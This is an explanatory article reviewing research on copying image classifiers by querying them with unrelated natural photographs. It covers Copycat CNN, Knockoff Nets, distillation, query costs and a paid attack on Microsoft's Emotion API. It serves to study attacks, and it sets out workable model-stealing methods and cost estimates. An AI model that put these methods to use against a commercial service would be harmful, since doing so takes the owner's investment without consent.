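# Copying image classifiers by querying them with unrelated natural images

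## How a classifier can be copied through its answers, and what was believed before 2018

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and recording its outputs, without seeing its inner workings. One much-studied target is the image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or facial expressions. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) reported that a classifier can be copied with ordinary photographs of unrelated things as well as with pictures of what it classifies. A bird classifier, for example, could be copied with photographs of things other than birds. Researchers have since argued over when, how well and why unrelated photographs work.

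The classifier under attack is called the victim, and the model that the attacker trains is called the copy. Names vary, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), lists eleven other terms for the copy, including knockoff, surrogate and student. The victim usually sits behind a prediction service, where a company keeps the model on its own machines and charges customers for each picture they submit. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries an attacker can afford is the budget. In 2016 Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*). The owner may have spent far more than that on collecting images, paying people to label them and tuning the network. A cheap copy lets the attacker avoid those costs and stop paying fees. The attacker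 can also study the copy freely, for instance to find pictures that will fool the victim.

### From picture to answer

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a bird classifier with three classes, sparrow, gull and warbler, is given a picture of a dog, it still outputs probabilities for the three birds, because it has no class for dogs and cannot reject an image. If the logits are 1.8, 1.1 and 0, the softmax gives about (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so sparrow is the most probable class. This output is useless for identifying the dog, but it is good data about the classifier because it records what the network computes for that image.

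Services differ in how much of this they return. A soft answer gives the probability of every class, here (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A label-only answer gives only the top class, "sparrow". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists two options in between, the top label with its score and the top few labels with theirs, and one that reveals more than the full set of probabilities, the raw logits. The early services that Tramèr and colleagues examined, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, all returned high-precision confidence values.

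### The two steps of the attack

The attacker first draws pictures from a collection of unlabelled images, called the image pool, sends them to the victim and stores each picture with the victim's answer. These pairs form the transfer set. The attacker then picks a network and trains it in the usual way until its outputs on those pictures resemble the victim's. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, stress that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, its training images or even the meaning of its classes.

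Attackers usually start with a pretrained model, a network that has already learned to classify a large general dataset such as ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 object categories). They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new task. In the procedure that Correia-Silva and colleagues describe, the attacker keeps the pretrained weights, replaces the last layer with a randomly initialised one that has as many outputs as the victim has classes, and trains on the transfer set. The copy therefore starts with many general features for recognising edges, textures and objects that did not come from the victim.

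Training needs a number that measures how far the copy is from the victim's answer, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If the victim's answer is $p$ and the copy's is $q$, the loss on one picture is

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

and the training procedure lowers its average over the transfer set. For a label-only answer, $p$ is 1 for the named class and 0 elsewhere.

Back to the dog. The victim's answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the copy's, at this point in its training, is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With the soft answer the loss is

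$$-(0.6 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.99$$

With the label alone, the loss has only the sparrow term and equals $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. This is lower than the soft loss but doesn't indicate a better fit, because the two losses have different minimums. The soft loss cannot fall below about 0.90, its value when the copy reproduces (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) exactly, so it is only 0.09 above its minimum. The label-only loss can fall to zero, but only if the copy assigns probability 1 to "sparrow" for the image of a dog.

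The direction of the correction is more informative than the size of the loss. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) shows that, at a softmax temperature of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the copy's logit for class $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, the copy's probability for that class minus the victim's. Training therefore lowers the logit when the copy's probability is higher than the victim's and raises it when it is lower.

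| | Sparrow | Gull | Warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with the soft answer | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Slope with the label alone | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Training on either answer raises sparrow and lowers the other two. With the soft answer, the changes are smaller and stop once the copy matches the victim's proportions, including gull being three times as probable as warbler. With the label, they never stop, and gull is pushed down twice as hard as warbler, although the victim ranked gull higher. The label also doesn't show how close the call was, since a picture that the victim scores at 0.46 for sparrow and 0.44 for gull gets the same "sparrow" as one it scores at 0.99. An attacker who sees only labels needs many pictures on both sides of the boundary between sparrow and gull to locate it. Returning only labels should therefore make copying take more queries, but it doesn't obviously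 prevent it.

### Distillation

Training one model on another's outputs was a standard technique before anyone used it for theft. Hinton and colleagues call it distillation, and the term "transfer set" also goes back to their paper. They used it because the most accurate models were too big and slow to serve to many users. They trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits and then trained a smaller one to match its outputs as well as the true labels. The large network made 67 errors on the test set. The small network made 146 when it was trained on the true labels alone and 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

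They attribute this to the information carried by the probabilities of the wrong classes. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and the ratio shows how the large network generalises. When a network is confident, these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, which flattens the distribution. An attacker who receives probabilities can get the same effect without access to the logits. Jagielski and colleagues raise each returned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale; at $T = 2$ the dog's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19).

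The copying attack is distillation by someone with less access to the original network and its data. Hinton's group had the large network, its training images and their correct labels. Orekondy and colleagues point out that their attacker has none of these and chooses images independently of the victim's training data.

### Accuracy and agreement

Papers measure a copy's success in two ways. Relative accuracy is the copy's accuracy on test images from the victim's task, divided by the victim's accuracy on the same images. A value of 0.90× means the copy classifies nine-tenths as many images correctly as the victim does. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test images to which the copy and victim give the same label, whether or not the label is correct.

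Relative accuracy and agreement can differ widely. Suppose the test set has 100 photographs of birds, and the victim labels all but numbers 1 to 20 correctly, while the copy labels all but numbers 21 to 40 correctly. Both get 80 right, so relative accuracy is 1.00×, but they give different labels on 40 photographs, so agreement is only 60%. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2016 that a copy could predict the true labels better than the victim while matching it poorly. The gap is limited, however, because two models that are each right on a share $a$ of the images must agree on at least $2a - 1$ of them. If both are 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90%.

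The right measure depends on what the copy is for. Someone who wants a free bird classifier only needs accuracy, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the victim needs a copy that also makes the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect.

They also measured how much agreement an attacker can reasonably expect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they gave the attacker the victim's exact training set and training procedure. Agreement on the test images reached 93.4%, where accuracy was about 90%. Reusing the victim's random starting weights and the order of its training examples raised agreement only to 93.7%, and they attributed the remaining disagreement to randomness in the computing hardware. This is one small dataset, so 93.4% isn't a universal ceiling, but it suggests that a copy with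 agreement in the low nineties may have little left to gain from better images. On images of pure random noise, agreement was 60.2%, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which images it was measured on.

### The state of knowledge in early 2018

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that simple models can be copied using meaningless inputs. Their clearest case is logistic regression with two classes, which multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Reversing that conversion turns each returned probability into a linear equation in the $d + 1$ unknown numbers, so any $d + 1$ independent inputs determine the model exactly, whether or not they resemble real data. The attack needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price. Small neural networks, with one hidden layer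 of 20 units, were harder to copy because their equations cannot be solved directly, but an average of 5,410 random queries gave copies that matched the victim on more than 99.9% of tested inputs. Withholding the probabilities made copying harder but did not prevent it. With labels alone, copying similar networks took an average of 108,200 queries, or about 100 per parameter, to reach 99.16% agreement on test data.

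Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked image-classifying neural networks that returned only labels. Their main victim was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 images, with an accuracy of 94.97%. The researchers trained a first copy on a small set of digits labelled by the victim. They then shifted each image's pixels in the direction that would change the copy's score for its label fastest, and sent the shifted images to the victim as well. This doubled the set each round. After six rounds, a copy that started from 150 digits out of the standard test set reached 81.20% accuracy, or 0.86× the victim's. One that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%, or 0.71×. Copies of a traffic-sign classifier, started from 500 or 1,000 real traffic-sign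 images, got between 60% and 71% of test images right. The researchers also tried random noise as queries, but the copies failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise is not representative of the images the victim normally receives.

Those accuracies may not be the best that anyone could have achieved. Papernot and colleagues wanted the copy for making images that fool the victim, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled up to 84.24% of the digits they altered. They found no strong link between a copy's accuracy and its usefulness for this purpose, so they had little reason to push accuracy higher. They also trained their copies from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained model.

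One group had used unrelated inputs to copy models simple enough to solve for, and the other had made rough copies of deep networks by starting from images of the kind those networks classified. Neither had shown that a deep image classifier could be copied accurately without images from its task, and there was reason to doubt it. At 100 queries per parameter, a network with 193 million parameters (the size of one that Jagielski and colleagues later attacked) would need about 19 billion label-only queries, or nearly $10 million at Google's 2016 price. This estimate assumes that the number of queries needed keeps rising with the number of parameters, which experiments on tiny networks could not establish. But Correia-Silva and colleagues, reviewing the same work in 2018, also judged that the equation-solving approach did not seem to scale to deep networks, and they called it an open question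 whether such networks could easily be copied.

An older distillation result from Hinton and colleagues suggested the opposite. They removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the small network never saw one during training. It still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, and after the researchers corrected a single number, its bias against that class, it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned about 3s entirely from the large network's answers to other digits. However, those were still handwritten digits, and the researchers had full access to the large network.

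## Copycat CNN, 2018: copying with three million unrelated photographs

The 2018 paper on Copycat CNN tested the harder case, in which the attacker has no images from the victim's task and receives only labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues took the idea from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. These suggested to them that a network's classes cover a much wider range of images than its training set does. They reasoned that a network can operate without images from its task, and hypothesised that it can also learn the task without them.

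The first half of the hypothesis is clearly true of a softmax classifier, which sorts any picture into one of its classes. The second half doesn't follow, because a bird classifier could label every photograph of a kitchen and those labels could still contain too little information about birds to train a copy. The hypothesis therefore had to be tested by experiment.

The attacker's image pool held 3,420,662 photographs, of which 3,297,259 came from two ImageNet collections and 123,403 from Microsoft COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The researchers discarded the original labels, sent every photograph to the victim and stored only the top class it returned. They used the same pool against every victim, but converted it to greyscale for the face classifier because most of the face photographs were grey and copies trained on colour images were about 2% less accurate.

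The victim and the copy were both VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network. For each task, both started from the same pretrained weights, which came from a face-recognition network for the facial-expression task and from ImageNet for the other tasks.

### Five networks on three tasks

The tasks were to recognise seven facial expressions, to sort small pictures into nine kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks, and to decide whether a satellite image contains a pedestrian crossing. For each task the researchers trained five networks. The first was the victim. The second represented what a competitor could build without copying, and was trained on a separate, usually smaller set of task images with their true labels. The other three were copies. One was trained on the unrelated photographs, one on the competitor's task images with the victim's labels instead of the true ones, and one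 on both in turn.

The accuracies below are averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Network | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Small model: task images, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Copy: unrelated images | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Copy: task images, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
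| Copy: unrelated images, then task images | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

With unrelated images alone, relative accuracy was 0.94× for expressions and 0.99× for both objects and crossings. Adding task images helped noticeably only with expressions.

The comparison with the small model matters most in practice, since someone who can collect and label a modest set of pictures might not bother to copy anything. The copy trained on unrelated images was ahead in all three tasks, by 0.5, 11.9 and 2.2 percentage points. The 0.5-point lead, in the expression task, means little because the test had 1,236 photographs, and sampling error on a set of that size is about one point. The small model for that task learned from only 980 original face photographs, which the researchers expanded to 65,660 by cropping, rotating and blurring them.

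Correia-Silva and colleagues infer that the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, may be more useful to a copy than correct labels. The origin of the test images could explain much of the copy's lead over the small model more simply. In the object task, the victim's training images and the test images both came from CIFAR-10, while the small model trained on STL-10, a different dataset with the same classes. In the crossing task, the victim's images and the test images were both European, while the small model's came from America and Asia. Only the expression task used test images from a dataset that neither the victim nor the small model had trained on, and there the copy had practically no lead.

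The results from the two networks that shared the same task images fit this explanation. Using the victim's labels instead of the true ones raised accuracy from 82.1% to 90.0% on objects, but only from 82.5% to 83.4% on expressions. The victim's labels probably passed on some of the benefit of training on data that matched the test. That benefit would be useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that a victim's labels are better than true ones in general.

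### The attack on Microsoft's Emotion API

Correia-Silva and colleagues had trained those victims themselves. They also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API, which scored each photograph for eight emotions, with the scores summing to one. eWeek's *Microsoft Machine Learning Advances to Sensing Emotions* quoted Microsoft's advice to treat the highest-scoring emotion as the one detected, and the researchers stored only that emotion. They left out contempt because the API chose it for fewer than 60 of the 3.42 million photographs. Their pricing tier required customers to mark the face in each picture, so they marked the whole picture as a face, even if it showed none. The queries cost $342.07 and took just under four days at ten queries a second.

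The copy trained on unrelated images scored 34.1% on the expression test, or 0.97 times the API's own score of 35.1%. A copy trained only on the small set of face photographs, which cost $6.57 to label, scored 35.4%.

The API itself scored only 35.1%, while random guessing among seven expressions would yield 14.3% and the researchers' own victim reached 88.7% on the same test. The researchers don't explain the low score. In *Evaluation of Selected APIs for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions*, Kutt, Sobczyk and Nalepa tested Microsoft's related Face API on several sets of posed faces, including the set Correia-Silva and colleagues used for testing. It did well on joy and surprise but generally poorly on anger, fear and sadness, often mistaking fear for surprise and sadness for no emotion. Doing poorly on several expressions sharply lowers a score averaged over classes. A classifier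 that recognised two and a half of the seven expressions perfectly and never recognised the rest would score about 35%. Marking the whole picture as the face may have lowered the API's score further.

This makes the 0.97× figure weaker evidence than it looks. The copy scored well above chance, so it did learn something. But two classifiers that are each right about a third of the time can be right on entirely different pictures, and the researchers didn't measure how often the copy and the original agreed. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that someone could send millions of mostly irrelevant photographs to a commercial service for a few hundred dollars.

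Nobody can repeat the attack on that service today. According to a developer's notice on NuGet's *Glav.CognitiveServices.FluentApi.Emotion* page, Microsoft deprecated the separate Emotion service. The company made emotion scores available through the Face API, but in June 2022 it closed emotion recognition there to new customers and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the difficulty of inferring emotional states from faces across regions and demographic groups, but doesn't mention copying.

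### How unrelated the photographs were

The word "unrelated" fits the object task least well of the three, because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, birds, trucks and ships. Orekondy and colleagues later measured this kind of overlap for their own victims. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Correia-Silva tested the effect of the overlap in the object task by removing every ImageNet category that might overlap with the nine objects, about 26.5% of the images, and replacing them with other images to keep the number of queries the same. Averaged over three attacks, the copy's performance fell by 1.13% with 100,000 queries and by 0.6% with 500,000.

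So the attack did not depend on the overlapping photographs. However, the copies in this test started from VGG-16 weights trained on ImageNet, which included the categories that Correia-Silva had removed from the queries. The copies therefore had features for telling dogs from trucks before they received any of the victim's outputs. The test shows that the attacker doesn't need to send pictures of dogs, but it doesn't show whether a copy could learn the task if it had never been trained on them.

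The expression task has a similar problem. The copy started from a network trained to recognise faces, so it needed to learn how seven expressions differ but not what a face looks like. Some photographs in the pool also show people, as many COCO images do, and Correia-Silva and colleagues didn't count how many.

Satellite images of crossings are the clearest case of the three, because photographs taken at ground level look quite unlike them. The copy still reached 95.0%, but the task has only two classes, so the copy had only one boundary to learn, and random guessing scores 50%.

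The first paper also set no limit on queries. It sent 3.42 million to a victim object classifier trained on 45,000 images, or 76 queries per training image. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in its comparison of earlier methods, listed Copycat CNN as needing no knowledge of the victim's task but not as working within a limited number of queries. This fairly described the 2018 results, although the 2018 paper had not tested smaller numbers of queries. Correia-Silva and colleagues named the small number of classes and tasks as limitations of their work.

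### The follow-up of 2021

Correia-Silva and colleagues addressed several of these points in a longer 2021 paper, also called Copycat CNN. They attacked seven victims with between two and 101 classes. They removed duplicate files from the pool, which left 3,088,392 images. They also stopped using the average of the victim's training images, which the network subtracts from each input. The 2018 copies had relied on this average, but an outsider would probably not have it.

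The table gives each copy's relative accuracy. AlexNet is an older and less capable network than VGG-16.

| Task (classes) | Victim's accuracy | Copy: task images | Copy: unrelated images | AlexNet copy: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions (101) | 69.2% | 0.583× | 0.967× | 0.780× |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 99.6% | 0.945× | 0.996× | 0.992× |
| Facial expressions (7) | 88.7% | 0.938× | 0.981× | 0.837× |
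| Objects (9) | 95.2% | 0.944× | 0.984× | 0.910× |
| Pedestrians (2) | 99.9% | 0.986× | 0.997× | 0.978× |
| House numbers (10) | 92.4% | 0.987× | 0.990× | 0.916× |
| Traffic signs (30) | 97.9% | 0.842× | 1.000× | 0.958× |

The thesis labels the same figures as F1-scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, so it is unclear which measure they represent.

The digit result is better evidence than anything in the first paper that the queries can be truly unrelated to the task, since photographs of animals and kitchens look nothing like handwritten digits. The human-action result shows that copying works with larger numbers of classes, at least up to 101. It also shows how a small set of task images can fail. The frames for each action came from just two videos, and a model trained on them with true labels scored 29.7%. Using the victim's labels instead raised that only to about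 40%, while the copy trained on unrelated photographs reached about 67%. Variety in the queries seems to have mattered more here than relevance, but the comparison is uneven because there were 3 million unrelated photographs and only about 100,000 task images.

**Class balance.** In 2018 the researchers tried to match the proportion of images per class in the victim's training set. This meant discarding more than 40% of the labelled images, and the copies didn't improve. They suggested that having fewer images might have cancelled out any benefit. The follow-up makes this less likely, because discarding 40% of the pool would still leave about two million images, and most of the new copies stopped improving long before that. Exact proportions probably don't matter much once every class has enough examples. The thesis found no relationship between a class's score and the number of images the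 victim had assigned to it, which supports this explanation.

For the 2021 copies, the researchers equalized the number of training images per class by repeating images in rare classes and dropping some from common ones. Relative accuracy on expressions rose from 0.937× to 0.981×, while on objects it hardly changed. Balancing may have caused the rise, but other parts of the procedure had also changed, and results vary from run to run. When the researchers trained three expression victims and copied each, relative accuracy averaged 0.967× with a standard deviation of 0.013.

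A victim that never returns some of its classes is a worse problem. The researchers sent three million images of random pixels to each victim. The house-number and pedestrian victims each put all of them in one class, and the human-action victim used only five of its 101 classes. A copy cannot learn a class for which it has no examples, which is one reason noise fails as queries. Natural photographs produced examples of every class for all seven victims, but the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for other victims.

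**Number of queries.** The researchers trained copies on 100,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 3 million images. They describe most of the curves as flat from 100,000 onwards, with human actions levelling off only after 1 million. Their cost estimates are more cautious. For these, they count a copy as successful above 0.90× and assume 100,000 queries for three of the victims and 500,000 for the other four. By both measures, the 3.42 million queries used in 2018 were far more than needed to copy most of these victims.

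Copying the Microsoft service took more queries. The copy passed 0.90× only with 1 million queries and reached 0.962× with 1.5 million, and doubling that number added almost nothing. One possible reason is that the researchers' own victim models shared an architecture with their copies, whereas Microsoft's model probably did not. The price had also risen tenfold, from $0.10 to $1.00 per 1,000 queries, so a copy that passed 0.90× would have cost at least $1,000.

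Correia-Silva and colleagues calculated how much a service would have to charge before copying cost more than paying people to label the victim's training images. This break-even price ranged from $1.68 per 1,000 queries for pedestrians to $90.15 for human actions, always above Microsoft's price. The highest figure is inflated because it counts 1.78 million video frames as separate labelling jobs, when a person could label a whole video at once. The estimate also leaves out the cost of collecting the images, and including it would make copying more attractive.

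To see why the photographs worked, the researchers looked at the 4,096 numbers that the victim computes just before its class scores. They plotted these in two dimensions for the digit and expression victims, and the unrelated images fell around the training images of the same class. The plots are weak evidence because the researchers had picked out nearby unrelated images of the same class for each training image, so some closeness was inevitable. They had also rescaled the two groups separately, which removes any overall offset between them.

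The paper then compared heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The victim and the copy usually relied on similar regions, such as the eyes and mouth for facial expressions, though the match was poorer for human actions. The comparison was by eye and covered few pictures.

The AlexNet copies, whose architecture differed from the victims', did worse than the VGG-16 copies on every task, and much worse on human actions and expressions. Most of that loss came from AlexNet itself. Trained directly on the victims' own images and true labels, AlexNet reached only 58.0% on human actions and 79.3% on expressions, and the copies achieved at least 92.9% of AlexNet's performance with the original data. On pedestrians the copy outperformed the AlexNet trained on the original data, at about 97.7% against 90.8%, perhaps because the victim's 23,520 training images were too few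 for AlexNet. An attacker can therefore copy a victim without matching its architecture, but a weak network limits how well the copy performs. Neither paper compared labels with full probabilities, or a pretrained copy with one trained from scratch.

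## Knockoff Nets, 2018 to 2019: which images, which answers and which architecture

Orekondy and colleagues made the first of those comparisons in *Knockoff Nets*, released in December 2018 and presented at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2019. They don't cite Copycat CNN, so they probably arrived at the idea independently. Their experiments also address some weak points of the first Copycat paper. The target classifiers had up to 256 classes instead of nine, the attacker had 60,000 queries instead of 3.42 million, and the researchers repeated each attack with different image pools to see how much the choice of images mattered.

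### What the attacker knows

The attacker receives soft answers but doesn't know the victim's architecture, its training images or what its classes mean. Someone attacking a bird classifier would see 200 probabilities without knowing that the seventeenth stands for a kind of sparrow, or that any of them stand for birds. Training works anyway, because it only has to bring each of the copy's outputs close to the victim's corresponding output.

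Tramèr and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knew the victim's model family. When Orekondy and colleagues tried that approach on their own victims, the copies did no better than chance.

The Knockoff Nets attacker still has considerable resources. An independent reproduction, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), lists them as a complete set of probabilities for every query, unlimited memory and computing power, and publicly available pretrained networks. The Copycat attacker received only labels, so the drop from millions of queries to 60,000 doesn't by itself show that the newer attack was more efficient.

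In the simplest version, the attacker draws images at random from the pool, without repeats, until the query budget runs out. This can waste queries, for example by sending a bird classifier thousands of pictures of dogs. Orekondy's group also designed a policy that learns from the victim's answers which images to send next, but the accuracies below come from random draws unless stated otherwise.

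They trained four victims on public datasets.

| Victim's task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Queries per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 23,300 | 6,400 | 2.6 |
| Bird species | 200 | 6,000 | 5,800 | 10 |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 14,300 | 1,300 | 4.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 34,100 | 1,000 | 1.8 |

The last column gives the budget of 60,000 divided by the number of training images. This ratio was 76 for the Copycat object classifier. The eye-disease victim grades diabetic damage in photographs of the retina from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage).

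Every victim was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet. In the main comparison, the copy was also a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. Orekondy and colleagues used the same training settings for every attack, which makes the results more realistic because an attacker with no test images from the task would have trouble tuning the settings for each victim.

### Accuracy by image pool

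Knockoff Nets drew its queries from four pools of images. Two were collected without regard to the victims: the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and about 550,000 Flickr photographs from OpenImages. The third, used for reference, was each victim's own training images. The fourth combined the other pools, including the training images of all four victims, for a total of 2.2 million images.

The table gives each copy's accuracy, with its relative accuracy in brackets. The columns for the combined pool, ImageNet and OpenImages show results for 60,000 random queries.

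| Task | Victim | Copy: victim's training images | Copy: combined pool | Copy: ImageNet | Copy: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05×) | 76.6% (0.97×) | 75.4% (0.96×) | 73.6% (0.93×) |
| Birds | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92×) | 68.3% (0.89×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 65.6% (0.86×) |
| Scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99×) | 68.3% (0.91×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) |
| Eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93×) | 48.9% (0.84×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 47.0% (0.81×) |

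When the query images came from ImageNet or OpenImages, the copies reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the victim's accuracy. Most of the Copycat results were higher, but Knockoff Nets used far fewer queries, and three of its four tasks had many more classes than the Copycat object classifier.

The column for the victim's own training images helps show how much of the loss comes from using unrelated ones. On birds, the copy trained on ImageNet photographs was 8.5 points less accurate than the victim. But a copy trained on the victim's own 6,000 bird photographs was also 6.2 points less accurate, so the unrelated images account for only about two points of the gap. The attacker sent ten times as many ImageNet photographs as bird photographs, so the comparison is uneven. It is still close to the choice a real attacker faces, because unlabelled photographs of arbitrary things are much easier to get than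 photographs of 200 bird species. On the other three tasks, copies trained on the victim's own images were 6.6 to 7.9 points more accurate than copies trained on ImageNet.

The object copy trained on the victim's images was more accurate than the victim. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of soft answers, which are probabilities that discourage a network from fitting its training labels too closely.

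The combined pool did better than ImageNet by at most 1.8 points, even though it contains the images that the victims learned from. The gain was small because the attacker drew images at random. A sample of 60,000 from 2.2 million images takes in less than 3% of the pool, so it would include only about 160 of the 6,000 bird photographs.

The results for ImageNet and OpenImages never differed by more than 0.04×, with ImageNet slightly better for objects and birds and OpenImages for scenes. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, diverse set of images makes a good transfer set. Two sets are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as both consist of ordinary photographs of a wide range of things. The results do suggest that it matters little which large public collection an attacker uses.

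Knockoff Nets has since become a standard attack, though researchers don't always run it with unrelated images. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) ran it using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, but set aside a fifth of the victim's own dataset to train the copy. Results from that setup aren't evidence of how well the attack works with unrelated images.

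### Label overlap

Orekondy and colleagues compared the lists of categories by hand to measure how related the pools were to each task. They counted a victim's class as overlapping if the pool had a category with the same meaning or a more specific one, such as "Maltese dog" for "dog".

| | Objects | Birds | Scenes | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with ImageNet | 108 of 256 (42%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 10 of 67 (15%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
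| Overlap with OpenImages | 114 of 256 (44%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The best ImageNet result, 0.96× for objects, is weaker evidence than the others that unrelated images work, because two-fifths of the victim's classes had a counterpart in the pool. The attacker was therefore often sending the victim pictures of things it had been trained to recognise, and those pictures could account for most of the result.

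The bird and eye-disease copies learned classes that were absent from the query images. Only two bird species overlapped, and a copy that had learned only those would have scored about 1%, but the copy scored 68.0%. For eye disease there was no overlap, and photographs of animals and furniture look nothing like a retina. The copy still graded 47.7% of the retinas correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing.

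Birds are a less extreme case than an overlap of 1% implies. Orekondy and colleagues describe their overlap figures as a soft lower bound and give hummingbirds as an example. The victim distinguishes three species of hummingbird, but none of them counts as overlapping because ImageNet has only one hummingbird category. In a random attack, however, the attacker never uses ImageNet's labels. The victim assigns probabilities to each hummingbird photograph, and these could help the copy separate the three species. ImageNet also has many other bird categories, including jays, finches and sandpipers. The bird result therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need pictures of the victim's exact classes, but not that the copy could have managed without pictures of birds.

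The eye disease task is the better test of copying with unrelated images, but its relative accuracy of 0.82× is harder to interpret because, with only five classes, guessing accounts for a large part of both models' scores. The victim scored 38.1 points above the guessing level and the copy 27.7, so by that measure the copy's relative performance was 0.73×.

The copy also looks better if we account for how the victim was trained. In the eye-disease dataset, the most common grade has 30 times as many images as the rarest. Orekondy and colleagues gave rare grades more weight when they trained the victim, which raised its test accuracy by about eight points. Without the weighting, a network trained on 34,100 retina photographs and clinicians' grades would have scored about 50%. The copy, trained without weighting on unrelated photographs, came within three points of that.

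Knockoff Nets also reports that the eye-disease victim tended to give confident answers whatever image it was shown. A confident soft answer contains little more information than a label, which may have made the copy less accurate. But one of the paper's printed examples is split almost evenly between no disease (0.30), moderate disease (0.29) and the most advanced stage (0.28).

For indoor scenes, the copy made with OpenImages was 3.4 points better than the one made with ImageNet, even though OpenImages had four matching classes and ImageNet had ten. The test set had only about 1,300 images, so part of that lead may be chance, but there is no sign that ImageNet's extra matches helped.

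Orekondy and colleagues also scored the copies of the object and scene classifiers separately on classes with and without a counterpart in the pool. The copies did better on classes with a counterpart, but still scored above 70% on the others. That figure is presumably a percentage of the victim's accuracy, since the scene copies' overall accuracy was below 70%.

The object victim could recognise the cartoon character Homer Simpson, one of the classes without a counterpart. It gave one unrelated photograph a probability of 0.81 for Homer Simpson and 0.07 for refrigerator. It gave another 0.41 for Homer Simpson and 0.09 each for backpack and petrol pump. These answers would make no sense to a person, but the copy trained on them recognised 92% of the real Homer Simpson pictures in the test set, according to Orekondy and colleagues. The test set averages 25 pictures per class, so the copy probably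 missed two or three. In one of these mistakes it confused two comic characters, giving Superman 0.42 and Homer Simpson 0.40.

A more direct test varied the share of each victim's training images that the combined pool contained, from 1% to 100%. Copies trained with random queries did about equally well throughout. However, the test could not have shown much of an effect, because it stopped at about 20,000 queries. That many random draws from the full pool would include only about 55 of the bird photographs, and removing most of them would hardly change the transfer set. Varying the overlap in labels instead of images also made no clear difference to random querying.

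None of these tests removes the influence of pretraining. Before the first query, every copy had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the 108 that matched the object victim's classes. Every victim had also started from ImageNet weights. As with Copycat CNN, the results show which images an attacker has to send, but not how much of the copy's ability came from the victim's answers.

### Accuracy and the number of queries

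Copies became more accurate as the query budget grew, but random queries were inefficient. With the combined pool, the bird copy needed 60,000 random queries to reach 68.3% accuracy, while the policy for choosing images reached it with 10,000. Querying with the 6,000 bird photographs from the victim's own training set gave 70.3%.

Orekondy and colleagues quote prices of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries for image-recognition services. At those prices, 60,000 random queries cost $60 to $120, and the 3.42 million queries of the first Copycat attack would have cost at least $3,420. The waste in random querying is a minor problem for an attacker who can spend that much.

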